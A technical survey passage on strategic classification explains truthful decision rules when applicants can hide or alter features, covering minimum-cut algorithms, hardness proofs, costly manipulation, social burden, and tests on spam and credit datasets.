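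Randomising doesn't lower the best possible error in this two-outcome problem. Suppose a rule accepts each description with some probability. The learner can instead draw a single number between 0 and 1, announce it, and accept every description whose probability is at least that high. Each agent's chance of acceptance stays the same, so the average error does too. At least one fixed threshold must therefore do as well as the average. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, credit the result to the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein.

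Even a good approximation can be hard to find. Either accepting everybody or rejecting everybody is right for at least half of all agents, so the better of the two is within a factor of 2 of the best rule. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard. But if no agent has more than two things to present, their algorithm comes within a factor of 1.1. When the best rule is right for 99% of agents, the algorithm finds one that is right for at least 90%.

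The difficulty depends mainly on how much choice deserving agents have. If each of them has only one thing to present, the problem is easy, whatever the undeserving agents can do. But Sher proved that the problem can be NP-hard even if each undeserving agent has only one thing to present. Hoefer and colleagues add that his proof works even if no agent has more than two options.

A perfect rule is easy to find if one exists. The learner accepts everything that no undeserving agent can present, and checks whether this lets in every deserving agent. The hard cases are those where some error is unavoidable.

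Several recent papers on learning allow graphs that are not transitive. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024), *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) and Hutton and colleagues all let agents move along a single arrow to an accepted description, and count errors after the move. The buyer who accepts only fresh-looking crates makes no errors by this measure. These papers study whether a learner can find a good classifier from examples or with few mistakes. A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't by itself limit the computing time, so these results don't contradict the hardness theorem.

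In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) drop the fixed graph and let a teacher choose which students to retest after they report their own exam scores.

### Agents who want different outcomes

With two outcomes and a transitive graph, a minimum cut finds the best rule even if agents disagree about which outcome is better. If an agent with description x prefers rejection and can present x′, a truthful rule must not accept x while rejecting x′. An infinite edge from x′ to x prevents this. The edge runs in the opposite direction from the one for an agent who wants to be accepted.

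With three outcomes, the hardness result of Zhang and colleagues applies to rules that don't randomise. It holds even if preferences are single-peaked, meaning the outcomes lie on a line and each agent likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite.

Their proof also uses MinSAT. Suppose a school has an early, a middle and a late class. For each variable, there is one pupil who has no preference among the classes, but the school must not put this pupil in the middle one. Two other pupils can pose as this pupil. One likes the early class best and the late class least, and the other has the opposite preferences. The school would rather put these two in the middle class.

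If the school gives the indifferent pupil the early class, it must also give that class to the pupil who likes early classes, who would otherwise pretend to be indifferent, but it can put the pupil who likes late classes in the middle class. If it gives the indifferent pupil the late class, it must also give that class to the pupil who likes late classes, but it can put the pupil who likes early classes in the middle class. Each choice therefore puts exactly one of the other two pupils in the middle class, just as a variable is either true or false.

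Each clause in the MinSAT problem corresponds to a pupil who likes the middle class best and can pose as some of the other pupils. If the school puts any of those others in the middle class, it has to put the clause's pupil there too, which adds 1 to its loss. Minimising the total loss solves MinSAT.

If the school may use lotteries, it can find the best truthful rule in polynomial time with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. The probabilities in a lottery can vary continuously, so the school no longer has to make all-or-nothing choices.

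### Several ranked outcomes

A minimum cut also works for more than two outcomes if all agents rank them the same way. For example, a university might reject applicants, waitlist them, admit them, or admit them with a scholarship. Zhang and colleagues give each description a chain of nodes, with one node per outcome, ordered from worst to best.

Suppose a college can reject an applicant, offer a place or offer a scholarship. As before, "low, high" applicants can present "missing, high". The table shows the college's loss for each outcome.

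| Description | Reject | Place | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing, high | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| low, high | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The college would like to give scholarships to the "missing, high" applicants and reject the "low, high" ones, but the second group would then hide their SAT scores and get scholarships too. The network for finding the best truthful rule has these edges:

- from s to the "reject" node of each description, with infinite capacity
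- from each outcome's node to the node for the next better outcome, with capacity equal to the cost of the worse outcome
- from each "scholarship" node to t, with capacity equal to the cost of a scholarship
- from each "missing, high" node to the "low, high" node for the same outcome, with infinite capacity

Each description gets the best outcome whose node is on the source side. For example, cutting the chain just after "place" means offering a place, and adds its cost to the cut's capacity. The infinite edges between the chains ensure that "low, high" applicants do at least as well as "missing, high" ones.

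| "missing, high" gets | Cheapest truthful outcome for "low, high" | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| reject | reject | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| place | place | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| scholarship | scholarship | 0 + 7 = 7 |

The minimum cut therefore offers everyone a place. A flow of 5 confirms this. All 5 units go from s through the "reject" node of "missing, high" to its "place" node. From there, 2 units continue to its "scholarship" node and cross to the "scholarship" node of "low, high". The other 3 cross to the "place" node of "low, high" and continue to its "scholarship" node. All 5 units then flow from that node to t.

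A cut could also cross a chain more than once, with "scholarship" on the source side but "place" on the sink side. Moving the lower nodes to the source side fixes this without raising the capacity, because the new cut severs fewer of the chain's edges and severs no infinite edge if the original severed none.

If the graph isn't transitive, the algorithm still finds the best truthful rule, but an untruthful rule may be better.

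### Lotteries between outcomes

With three or more outcomes, randomising can help even if every agent ranks them the same way. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two descriptions, where an agent with either one can present the other. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to every agent.

| Description | Cost of outcome 1 | Cost of outcome 2 | Cost of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | 0 | infinite |
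| B | 0 | infinite | 0 |

A truthful deterministic rule has to give both descriptions the same outcome, since otherwise an agent with one description would report the other. Every outcome gives the learner an infinite loss on one of the two. A randomised rule can give outcome 2 to A, and outcome 1 or 3 to B with equal probability. Either report then has an expected value of 2, so no agent gains by misreporting, and the learner has zero loss.

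This gap can't occur if the learner's costs are convex, meaning that for each description, the change in cost per unit of value to the agent never decreases as the outcomes become more valuable to the agent. The college's costs in the scholarship example are convex if the three outcomes are equally far apart in value. For "missing, high" they change by −4 and then −2, and for "low, high" by 3 and then 4. The costs for B are not convex, because outcome 2 costs more than an even lottery between its neighbours.

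The proof starts with any truthful randomised rule. If the rule gives some description a lottery between outcomes 1 and 3, the learner can shift probability from both to outcome 2 without changing the agent's expected value. By convexity, this doesn't raise the cost. The learner can repeat this until each description gets at most two neighbouring outcomes.

The learner then draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and uses it for every description. Each description gets the better of its two outcomes if r is no larger than the probability of that outcome, and the worse one otherwise. Suppose x gets outcome 3 with probability 0.7 and x′ gets it with probability 0.4, and both otherwise get outcome 2. If r is 0.5, x gets outcome 3 and x′ gets outcome 2. No value of r gives x′ a better outcome than x, so each of the resulting rules is truthful. Their average cost equals the cost of the randomised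 rule, so at least one of them has a cost no higher than that.

With only two outcomes, there is just one step between them, so costs are always convex. No randomised truthful classifier can therefore have a lower error than MINCUT.

When costs aren't convex, Zhang and colleagues replace each outcome's cost with the lowest expected cost of any lottery whose expected value equals that outcome. The new costs follow the convex envelope of the old ones and are therefore convex, so the layered network finds the best rule for them. The learner then replaces each outcome in this rule with its lowest-cost lottery. In the example, the new cost of outcome 2 for B is 0. The cut assigns outcome 2 to both descriptions, and the learner replaces B's outcome with an even lottery between outcomes 1 and 3. No description needs a lottery between more than two outcomes.

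A linear program would find the same rule more slowly. With the fastest algorithms known in 2021 and a fixed number of outcomes, the time to compute the cut grew roughly as the number of descriptions to the power of 2.5, while the exponent for the linear program was 4.74. Doubling the number of descriptions multiplied the time by about 6 for the cut and 27 for the linear program. Zhang and colleagues caution that algorithms for both problems keep improving. A linear program also generally returns a randomised rule, which a college could hardly use for admissions.

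### Costs that depend on all the decisions together

If the cost depends on the whole set of decisions, the learner may have to check every rule. Suppose one unknown rule has a cost of 0 and all others have a cost of 1. With 20 descriptions and three outcomes, there are about 3.5 billion rules, and finding that one has a cost of 1 eliminates only that rule.

Submodular costs avoid this problem because any two truthful rules can be combined into new rules that are also truthful. One new rule gives each description the better of the two outcomes it receives under the original rules, and the other gives it the worse. Standard algorithms for minimising submodular functions can therefore search among the truthful rules alone in polynomial time, although they are much slower than a minimum cut. Randomising still brings no advantage when there are two outcomes. For problems with more outcomes, Zhang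 and colleagues can find a randomised rule as close to the best as the learner wants.

They mention headcount limits as an application, but a strict limit doesn't meet their definition of submodularity. Suppose a college has 100 places and considers two groups of 60 applicants. It can accept either group, but not both. Submodularity requires the cost of accepting both, plus the cost of accepting neither, to be no higher than the sum of the costs of accepting each group alone. A strict limit makes the cost of accepting both infinite while the other costs stay finite, so the condition fails. A fixed overhead meets the condition because the college pays it twice if it accepts the groups under separate rules, but only once if it accepts them together.

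A fixed number of places can make the problem hard even if nobody misreports. If the college has to accept or reject each group as a whole, choosing the groups that make the best use of its places is a knapsack problem, as is the spammer's search for the cheapest disguise.

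## When changing an input has a price

In a manipulation graph, a change is either free or impossible, but most real changes fall in between. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who knew this could fill the attic with unread books, but they would have to buy them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game in which agents pay for the changes they make.

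### The jury and the contestant

The learner, whom Hardt and colleagues call the jury, publishes a classifier f that gives each description the value 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The agent, or contestant, has a true description x and presents the description y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2. A contestant whom the jury would accept anyway therefore changes nothing. Any other contestant finds the accepted description that costs least to reach, and moves there only if the cost is below 2. The jury's payoff is the share of contestants it judges correctly according to their true descriptions.

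The main result concerns separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂(y) is the price of presenting y, and c₁(x) is the amount the contestant already has towards that price. In the book example, both functions give the value of a family's collection. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more, and getting rid of books costs nothing. In the linear version, each feature has a price and only the total counts, so a contestant can offset the price of increasing one feature by decreasing another, as if the family sold books to buy a piano.

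### Why one threshold is enough

Presenting y to get in is worthwhile for a contestant if c₁(x) > c₂(y) − 2. A description with a lower c₂ is therefore worthwhile for everyone who would present one with a higher c₂. If the jury accepts several descriptions, only the lowest c₂ among them, s, affects who gets in. The contestants who get in are those with c₁(x) > s − 2, and the jury gets the same result by accepting every description with c₂(y) ≥ s. It only has to choose this one number, however many classifiers there are.

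Suppose a place at the school is worth slightly more than 60 books to every family. The school has records of six past students, who had 10, 40, 70, 80, 90 and 120 books at home. Those with 70, 80 and 120 did well. For each student, the algorithm calculates the largest collection the family would have been willing to show, which is 60 books more than it had. The algorithm only has to try these six numbers as thresholds, plus the option of accepting nobody, because any other threshold admits the same students as one of these options.

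| Books required | Students who get in | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | all six | 3 |
| 100 | 40 books or more | 2 |
| 130 | 70 books or more | 1 |
| 140 | 80 books or more | 2 |
| 150 | 90 books or more | 3 |
| 180 | 120 books | 2 |
| accept nobody | none | 3 |

The school should ask for 130 books, although no student in its records had that many.

With enough examples, this method is very likely to come within any chosen margin of the best accuracy any classifier could reach against such contestants. The number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially as the margin shrinks. The guarantee holds whatever rule determines who deserves acceptance, even if no fast algorithm could learn that rule in the ordinary setting. But the best possible accuracy may be poor, because the school can sort families only by how many books they started with. If that number predicts success poorly,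 every classifier will make many errors.

Hardt and colleagues extend the method to contestants who can choose the lowest-cost of k ways to change, each with its own separable cost. The jury needs k thresholds and accepts only descriptions that meet all of them. The running time grows roughly as m^k, where m is the number of examples. Any cost function on a finite set of descriptions can be written in this form, but k may then grow with the number of descriptions, which makes the method impractical.

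### Prices as a graph of affordable moves

If the jury doesn't randomise and acceptance is worth the same to everyone, the cost of a change affects who gets in only through whether it is less than the value of acceptance. The game is then equivalent to one on a manipulation graph with an arrow for each change that costs less than that value.

This graph is usually not transitive. A family with 10 books can afford to show 60, and a family with 60 can afford to show 110, but a family with 10 can't afford to show 110. MINCUT performs badly here because arrows link all six students in the example, directly or through a chain of arrows, so a truthful rule has to accept all of them or none and makes 3 errors either way. The threshold of 130 makes only 1 error because it relies on families buying books.

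The problem is still easy because separable costs satisfy foresight, the condition from Sher's work on persuasion. The hardest evidence to copy is the highest-cost description that a deserving agent can reach, since anyone else who can reach it can also reach every lower-cost description.

Foresight can fail if the cost is a distance, so that moving in any direction costs money. Suppose agents on a line can move up to 10 units either way. A deserving agent at 50 can present anything from 40 to 60. An undeserving agent at 42 can copy 40 but not 60, and one at 58 can copy 60 but not 40. Neither end is harder to copy, so the deserving agent's best choice depends on what else the jury accepts.

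Hardt and colleagues prove that such choices can make the problem NP-hard even if the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and a direct change never costs more than a series of changes with the same result. In their proof, acceptance is worth 2, and changing one description into another costs either 1.5 or 2.5. The costs therefore define a graph that links two descriptions when acceptance is worth more than the cost of changing one into the other.

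The proof starts from 3-SAT, a relative of MinSAT in which each clause lists three statements and the task is to make at least one statement in every clause true. The population has a deserving agent for each pair of clauses and an undeserving agent for each statement in each clause. Accepting a deserving agent's own description would let in a very large undeserving group, so the jury has to let the agent in by accepting an intermediate description. This description stands for two compatible statements, one from each clause in the pair, and the undeserving agents for those two statements can use it too.

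With three clauses, each deserving agent has a weight of 2 and each undeserving one a weight of 5/3. Letting in all three deserving agents gains 6. If the jury uses the same statement from each clause every time, it also lets in three undeserving agents and loses 5. A fourth would raise the loss to 6.67, which is more than the gain. The jury's gain therefore exceeds its loss only if it finds one statement per clause that don't contradict each other, which solves the 3-SAT problem. The theorem rules out fast algorithms that come within a certain margin of the best accuracy, and this margin shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a cruder approximation.

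### A test on spam reviews

Hardt and colleagues tested the one-threshold method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 of the 60 available features and gave changes to each a rough price. Removing a web address or phone number had a price of 1 per standard deviation, because spam without contact details earns less. The price was also 1 for gaining followers, but 0.1 for adding words or capital letters.

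They compared the method with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming. To make the test harder, they gave the simulated spammers different costs from those the method assumed, changing the prices at random and adding a penalty for the squared distance between the old and new descriptions, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. They also varied how far spammers were willing to move, from about 0.5 to 3 standard deviations along the price direction. The method beat the SVM even with little gaming and large errors in the assumed costs. Treating the SVM's score as another feature that is costly to change often improved accuracy further. The results show that the prices needn't be exact, but the test still assumed that spammers calculate their best responses perfectly.

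### Raising the bar

A stricter threshold also affects applicants who deserve to get in. Suppose a college's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant with a score of s deserves a place with probability s%. Each extra point costs an applicant 1, and a place is worth 20. If nobody paid for points, the best threshold would be 50, with an error of 25%. The table shows what happens when applicants can pay for points. The last column gives the average cost of reaching the threshold for deserving applicants, including those who wouldn't pay it.

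| Threshold | Lowest true score that gets in | Error | Average cost for the deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 29% | 4.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 26% | 7.2 |
| 70 | 50 | 25% | 11.4 |
| 80 | 60 | 26% | 17.1 |

A threshold of 70 keeps out the applicants with scores between 30 and 50 who would have bought enough points to pass a threshold of 50. It admits the same people as a threshold of 50 would if nobody bought points. But the applicants with scores between 50 and 70, a fifth of the total, have to buy points to get in, and 60% of them deserve a place.

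*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the cost in the last column the social burden. The paper assumes that looking more qualified costs money, looking less qualified is free, and nobody's true qualification changes. It proves that, under these conditions, any classifier more accurate than the ordinary threshold also imposes a higher burden. The last gains in accuracy can add a lot to the burden. In the example, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 lowers the error by one percentage point and increases the burden by more than half.

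They therefore recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes. After a disaster, for instance, people in need may find it very hard to change how they appear to an aid organisation, but the organisation needs to avoid giving much of its aid to people who game the system. A similar argument is a reason to prefer games in which both sides move at the same time. In the college example, every threshold from 60 to 70 is part of a Nash equilibrium of such a game. At 60, the applicants who buy points have true scores between 40 and 60, and half of them deserve a place, so the college gains nothing by rejecting them. A college that commits first to the most accurate rule chooses 70, the threshold with the highest burden in this range.

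A lottery could remove the reason to buy points. If the chance of admission rises evenly from 0 at a score of 40 to 100% at 60, each extra point raises it by 5 percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to the applicant, which is what the point costs, so nobody gains by buying any. The error is 25.3%, almost as low as with the best threshold. A graph of affordable moves can't represent this rule, because how much an applicant would pay for a move depends on how much it raises the chance of admission.

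#### Who bears the burden

The burden can differ between groups even if they are equally qualified. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same scores but pays 1.5 per point. At a threshold of 50, deserving members of this group face an average cost of 6.3, compared with 4.2 for the first group. At 70, the figures are 17.1 and 11.4, so the gap grows from 2.1 to 5.7. The second group can also afford only about 13 extra points, so at a threshold of 70, those with scores between 50 and 57 no longer get in.

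Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never narrows such a gap. Under mild conditions on the costs, the gap also grows as the threshold rises if deserving members of one group tend to have lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, they found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold above 58, the usual requirement for the best interest rates, would therefore increase the burden on Black borrowers more than on white borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed a cost for each extra point rather than measuring it.

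*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) proposes separate thresholds for different groups. In the college example, the second group can raise its scores by fewer points, so a threshold of about 63 is enough to keep out its applicants with true scores below 50. Using that threshold for the second group would lower the group's burden from 17.1 to 12.7 and make the college's decisions more accurate. Accepting the same share of each group is a different goal and may not reduce the burden, which depends on how far rejected applicants are from the threshold.

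### When the change is real

Studying for an exam may make a child a better student, unlike buying books for the attic. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that people who change their features become as qualified as those who already had them. Each feature has its own cost to change, and a person who responds to a linear classifier raises only the feature that adds most to the score per unit of cost. With a single feature, the best threshold lies between the ordinary one and the one designed for pure gaming, or equals one of them.

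In the college example, a threshold of 70 is still best if extra points reflect real learning. The error falls from 25% to 23%, because applicants who raise their scores to 70 then deserve a place with probability 70%. Shrivastava and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner doesn't know how much people improve, the best linear classifier for pure gaming never has a higher error than the best ordinary one.

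They then trained three kinds of classifier and simulated how people would respond and improve. The table gives the percentage of errors afterwards.

| Data | Ordinary | Designed for gaming | Designed for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| HELOC (credit) | 38.9 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Law School | 5.3 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| Synthetic | 36.6 | 21.1 | 6.3 |

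On the ACS Income data, 4,091 people changed something in response to the ordinary classifier, and 1,330 of them improved. Fewer people, 2,640, responded to the classifier designed for improvement, but 2,310 of them improved. On the Law School data, the classifier designed for gaming made almost six times as many errors as the ordinary one. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares the best possible classifiers rather than those that a training method finds.

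The simulations also treat every correlation in the data as a cause. Under that assumption, a child whose family filled the attic with books would be as likely to succeed as a child who grew up reading them. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causes from other correlations. In its loan example, a higher income helps someone repay, while education may only reflect a hidden factor such as family background.

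They prove that a classifier that uses only causal features can sometimes avoid all errors. Suppose people repay if their income plus help from their family is at least 40, and that families give either 0 or 10. People with incomes below 30 always default, those with 40 or more always repay, and those in between repay only if their family gives enough. If the bank requires an income of 40 and every applicant can raise theirs by at least 10, everyone with an income of 30 or more reaches 40 and repays. Anyone who can't reach 40 would have defaulted. The rule still works if applicants can raise their incomes further than the bank expected.

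In simulations with 20,000 people each, the best classifier gave less weight to the non-causal feature as people became willing to spend more on changes, and eventually ignored it. When people spent more than the classifier was trained for, a classifier with access to both features made errors, while one that used only the causal feature could still be perfect. Perfect accuracy is possible only if enough effort can outweigh the hidden factor. If outcomes are partly random at every income, leaving out non-causal features discards useful information, but it also limits how badly the classifier can fail when people change their behaviour.

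Góis and colleagues also respond to the argument about social burden. An applicant who gets a loan by gaming may later default and lose a home, so a stricter rule can help applicants in the long run. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and a stricter rule prevents defaults by 30% of applicants, because 20% improve instead of gaming and 10% are turned away. If the rule also costs applicants 1 more on average and has no other effects, their average loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. Applicants are then better off overall if a default loses the person who defaults more than 2/0.3, or about 6.7. The stricter rule doesn't help deserving applicants who already qualified and now have to spend more to get the same loan.

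### People who miscalculate

All these results assume that people respond in the best possible way. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this assumption with 100 participants, who had to advise a relative on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application. A chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

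| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants | Best possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | similar | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | similar | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | different | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | different | 24 | 1 |

In the hardest version, participants spent on average 4.1 hours too few on the most important part and 1.8 hours too many on the least important one. The chart was complete and accurate, so publishing a rule doesn't ensure that people respond to it well.

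Such mistakes can help or hurt the firm that makes the decisions. The firm benefits if they mainly lead unqualified applicants to fall short. But Ebrahimi and colleagues show that it can lose if qualified applicants outnumber unqualified ones among those who misjudge what they need and miss the threshold.

A learner who expects too much gaming also makes errors. If the college sets its threshold at 70 and nobody buys points, its error is 29%, the same as with a threshold of 50 when everyone buys whatever points are worth the cost. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this over-defence. They train classifiers against agents who fear losses more than they value equal gains, overestimate small chances, and judge outcomes against a rough idea of their own position. On six datasets, these classifiers were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate than one trained for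 rational agents when all agents behaved irrationally. When all agents were rational, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points worse to 1 better. The irrational agents were simulated using the same psychological ideas as the training, so the larger gains may not carry over to real people.

*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models agents who imitate similar agents that the classifier has already accepted. No fixed graph can describe these agents' options, because each agent's options depend on who else is accepted.

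### Costs that nobody knows

The college example becomes harder if applicants have different costs and the college can't tell who has which. Suppose each extra point costs half of them 0.5 and the other half 2. The first half can then add up to 40 points and the second half only 10. The best threshold is now 75, which admits low-cost applicants with original scores of at least 35 and high-cost applicants with original scores of at least 65. The error rises from 25% to about 27%.

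Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured such costs in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some lenders' apps do to calculate credit scores. They paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, for example to make more calls in a week or receive fewer text messages. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and messages were easier to change than calls. The average length of a person's calls was also easier to change than the variation in their length.

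Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to predict how people would respond to a scoring rule, and chose the rule that would be most accurate once people had responded. To test it, they offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had, for instance, a high income. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23% on average, but reduced the accuracy of the new method by about 8%. These participants had real money at stake and had to work out for themselves what to change, unlike the simulated agents in the other tests.

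## Learning a robust rule from examples

A college or bank that computes a minimum cut from records of past applicants gets the best classifier only for those records, which may not include the exact descriptions of new applicants. MINCUT can overfit badly, doing well on past cases but much worse on new ones.

### Why MINCUT overfits

MINCUT decides which descriptions in its sample to accept. Accepting a description also means accepting any new applicant who could present it. The cut gives no information about applicants who could not present any description in the sample, and the classifier rejects them by default.

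Krishnaswamy and colleagues illustrate this with two features that can each take any value between 0 and 1. Some applicants have both features and others have only one. The chance that a new applicant shares an exact value with anyone in the sample is zero, so an applicant with both features can never present a description that appears in the sample. MINCUT rejects all such applicants, however large the sample is.

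Suppose applicants deserve acceptance exactly when their first feature is above 0.5. The rule that accepts exactly these applicants is truthful and makes no errors. MINCUT also makes no errors on the sample, because no arrow joins two descriptions in the sample and the cut can classify each one separately. But it rejects every new applicant who deserves acceptance. Rounding the features to a few categories helps, because more applicants then share a description.

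### Hill-climbing over subset classifiers

Krishnaswamy and colleagues' first alternative to MINCUT combines several simple classifiers. Each one uses only a chosen subset of the features and rejects anyone who is missing any of them. A college might have one classifier for the SAT, one for the ACT and one for both. It accepts an applicant if at least one of these classifiers does. If 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject", the combined decision is the maximum of the separate ones.

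Any such maximum is truthful. Hiding a feature makes the classifiers that use it reject the applicant and doesn't change the other classifiers' decisions, so hiding can't help. Conversely, every truthful classifier is such a maximum. For each subset of features, one classifier can copy the truthful classifier's decisions about applicants who have exactly those features. The maximum of these copies accepts an applicant if the original would accept them after they hid some of their features, possibly none. Because the original is truthful, it accepts the same applicants when they hide nothing.

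The hill-climbing method looks for a good maximum in four steps:

1. Choose some subsets of the features and a standard type of classifier, such as logistic regression, for each subset.
2. Pick one subset classifier and find the past applicants whom all the others reject.
3. Retrain the chosen classifier on these applicants only.
4. Do the same for each of the other subset classifiers, and repeat the whole round until the number of errors stops falling.

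Everyone else in the sample is accepted no matter what the chosen classifier decides, so retraining can ignore them. If the training step finds the classifier with the fewest errors, no update can increase the total number of errors. Each round before the last corrects at least one more case, so there can be at most one more round than there are cases.

The result may still not be the best truthful rule, even on the sample. Suppose a college has records of three deserving applicants with high scores on both tests, two undeserving applicants with a high score only on the SAT, and two with a high score only on the ACT. All the subset classifiers start by rejecting everyone, which makes 3 errors. If the college trains the SAT classifier first, that classifier accepts everyone with a high SAT score and makes 2 errors. No deserving applicants remain for the other classifiers to accept, so the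 method stops. If the college first trains the classifier that uses both tests, that classifier accepts only applicants with two high scores and makes no errors.

The convergence proof applies when the classifiers are updated one at a time, but the published pseudocode retrains them all at once, each against the previous round's versions of the others. In the example, the SAT and ACT classifiers would then both start accepting high scores, and together they would admit all four undeserving applicants, raising the number of errors from 3 to 4.

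How much hill-climbing overfits depends on the VC dimension of the subset classifiers. This is the largest number of descriptions that classifiers of a given type can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For a minimum score on one test it is 1, because no minimum can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. For linear classifiers with k features it is k + 1. With n subset classifiers of VC dimension d and m examples, the error on new cases is very likely to exceed the error on the sample by at most an amount proportional to

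√( (d·n·log(dn)·log m + log(1/δ)) / m ),

where δ is the chance that this limit fails. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so the learner has to select a few of them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggest using all the subsets of a few valuable features, or all the subsets with one or two features. As the number of subsets grows, hill-climbing behaves more and more like MINCUT.

### Logistic regression with non-negative weights

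Krishnaswamy and colleagues' other alternative can use all the features at once. Ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a weight and accepts an applicant if

β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k ≥ 0.

The incentive-compatible version codes every feature with nonnegative values, counts a missing feature as 0, and allows no negative weights, so hiding a feature cannot raise the score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to fit the data better and resets any negative weight to zero after each step.

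The constant β₀ must be allowed to be negative. The published pseudocode resets it to zero too, but then no score could be negative and the classifier would accept everyone.

The method ignores features such as debt, where a higher value makes repayment less likely. A negative weight would reward applicants for hiding their debts, so the method sets the weight to zero. The learner can still make use of debt by replacing it with λ minus the debt, where λ is at least as large as any debt. An applicant who hides a debt then scores no better than someone with the largest one. The learner can also divide debts into ranges and give each range its own yes-or-no feature. This worked better in practice, and it also suits features for which a middle value is the best sign of repayment.

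### Tests on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods in 2021 on credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They selected equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. This left 614, 600, 820 and 13,272 applicants in the datasets. They then deleted 20% of all feature values at random to represent information that applicants really lacked. In each of 100 runs, they trained the classifiers on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

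They compared their methods with two standard ways of handling missing data. Imputation fills each gap with the feature's average or most common value. Reduced-feature modelling trains a separate classifier for each combination of available features. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions with four features per applicant. Applicants withhold information whenever it helps them, except in the last two rows.

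| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINCUT | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| MINCUT, features in ranges | 78.9 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| Hill-climbing | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Non-negative regression | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Imputation | 79.1 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Reduced-feature | 54.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Imputation, no withholding | 79.6 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
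| Reduced-feature, no withholding | 80.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |

MINCUT did no better than guessing on the Polish data, where all four features are numbers that rarely repeat exactly. Dividing these numbers into ranges raised MINCUT's accuracy to 69.2%. On the Taiwanese data, where the features already had a few ordered levels, MINCUT did slightly better than hill-climbing even without this step.

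Reduced-feature modelling had the highest accuracy on the Australian data when applicants reported all their features, but its accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 54.5% when they could withhold some. An applicant with four features can choose the classifier for any combination of them by withholding the rest, and needs only one of these classifiers to accept. Some of the classifiers have almost no training data. With 307 training cases and a fifth of the values missing, only about two applicants would have one particular feature and no others.

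Imputation worked well on the Australian and Polish data because the imputed values happened to count against applicants, which gave applicants little reason to hide anything. When the imputed values are favourable, applicants benefit from hiding a bad feature.

The next table shows the results with all available features, which numbered between 15 and 64. Hill-climbing used 30 single features and 30 pairs.

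| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINCUT | 49.6 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| MINCUT, features in ranges | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Hill-climbing, features in ranges | 78.2 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Non-negative regression | 79.8 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Non-negative regression, features in ranges | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Imputation, features in ranges | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
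| Imputation, features in ranges, no withholding | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |

With this many features, MINCUT was barely better than guessing, even after the features were divided into ranges, because few applicants had the same combination of values. Non-negative regression did best, with accuracy within 1 percentage point of what imputation achieved with honest applicants on three of the datasets, and within 3 points on the Taiwanese data. Protecting against withholding therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here. However, the deletions were random, whereas real gaps often occur together, as when an immigrant has no credit history at all.

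### How many examples a learner needs

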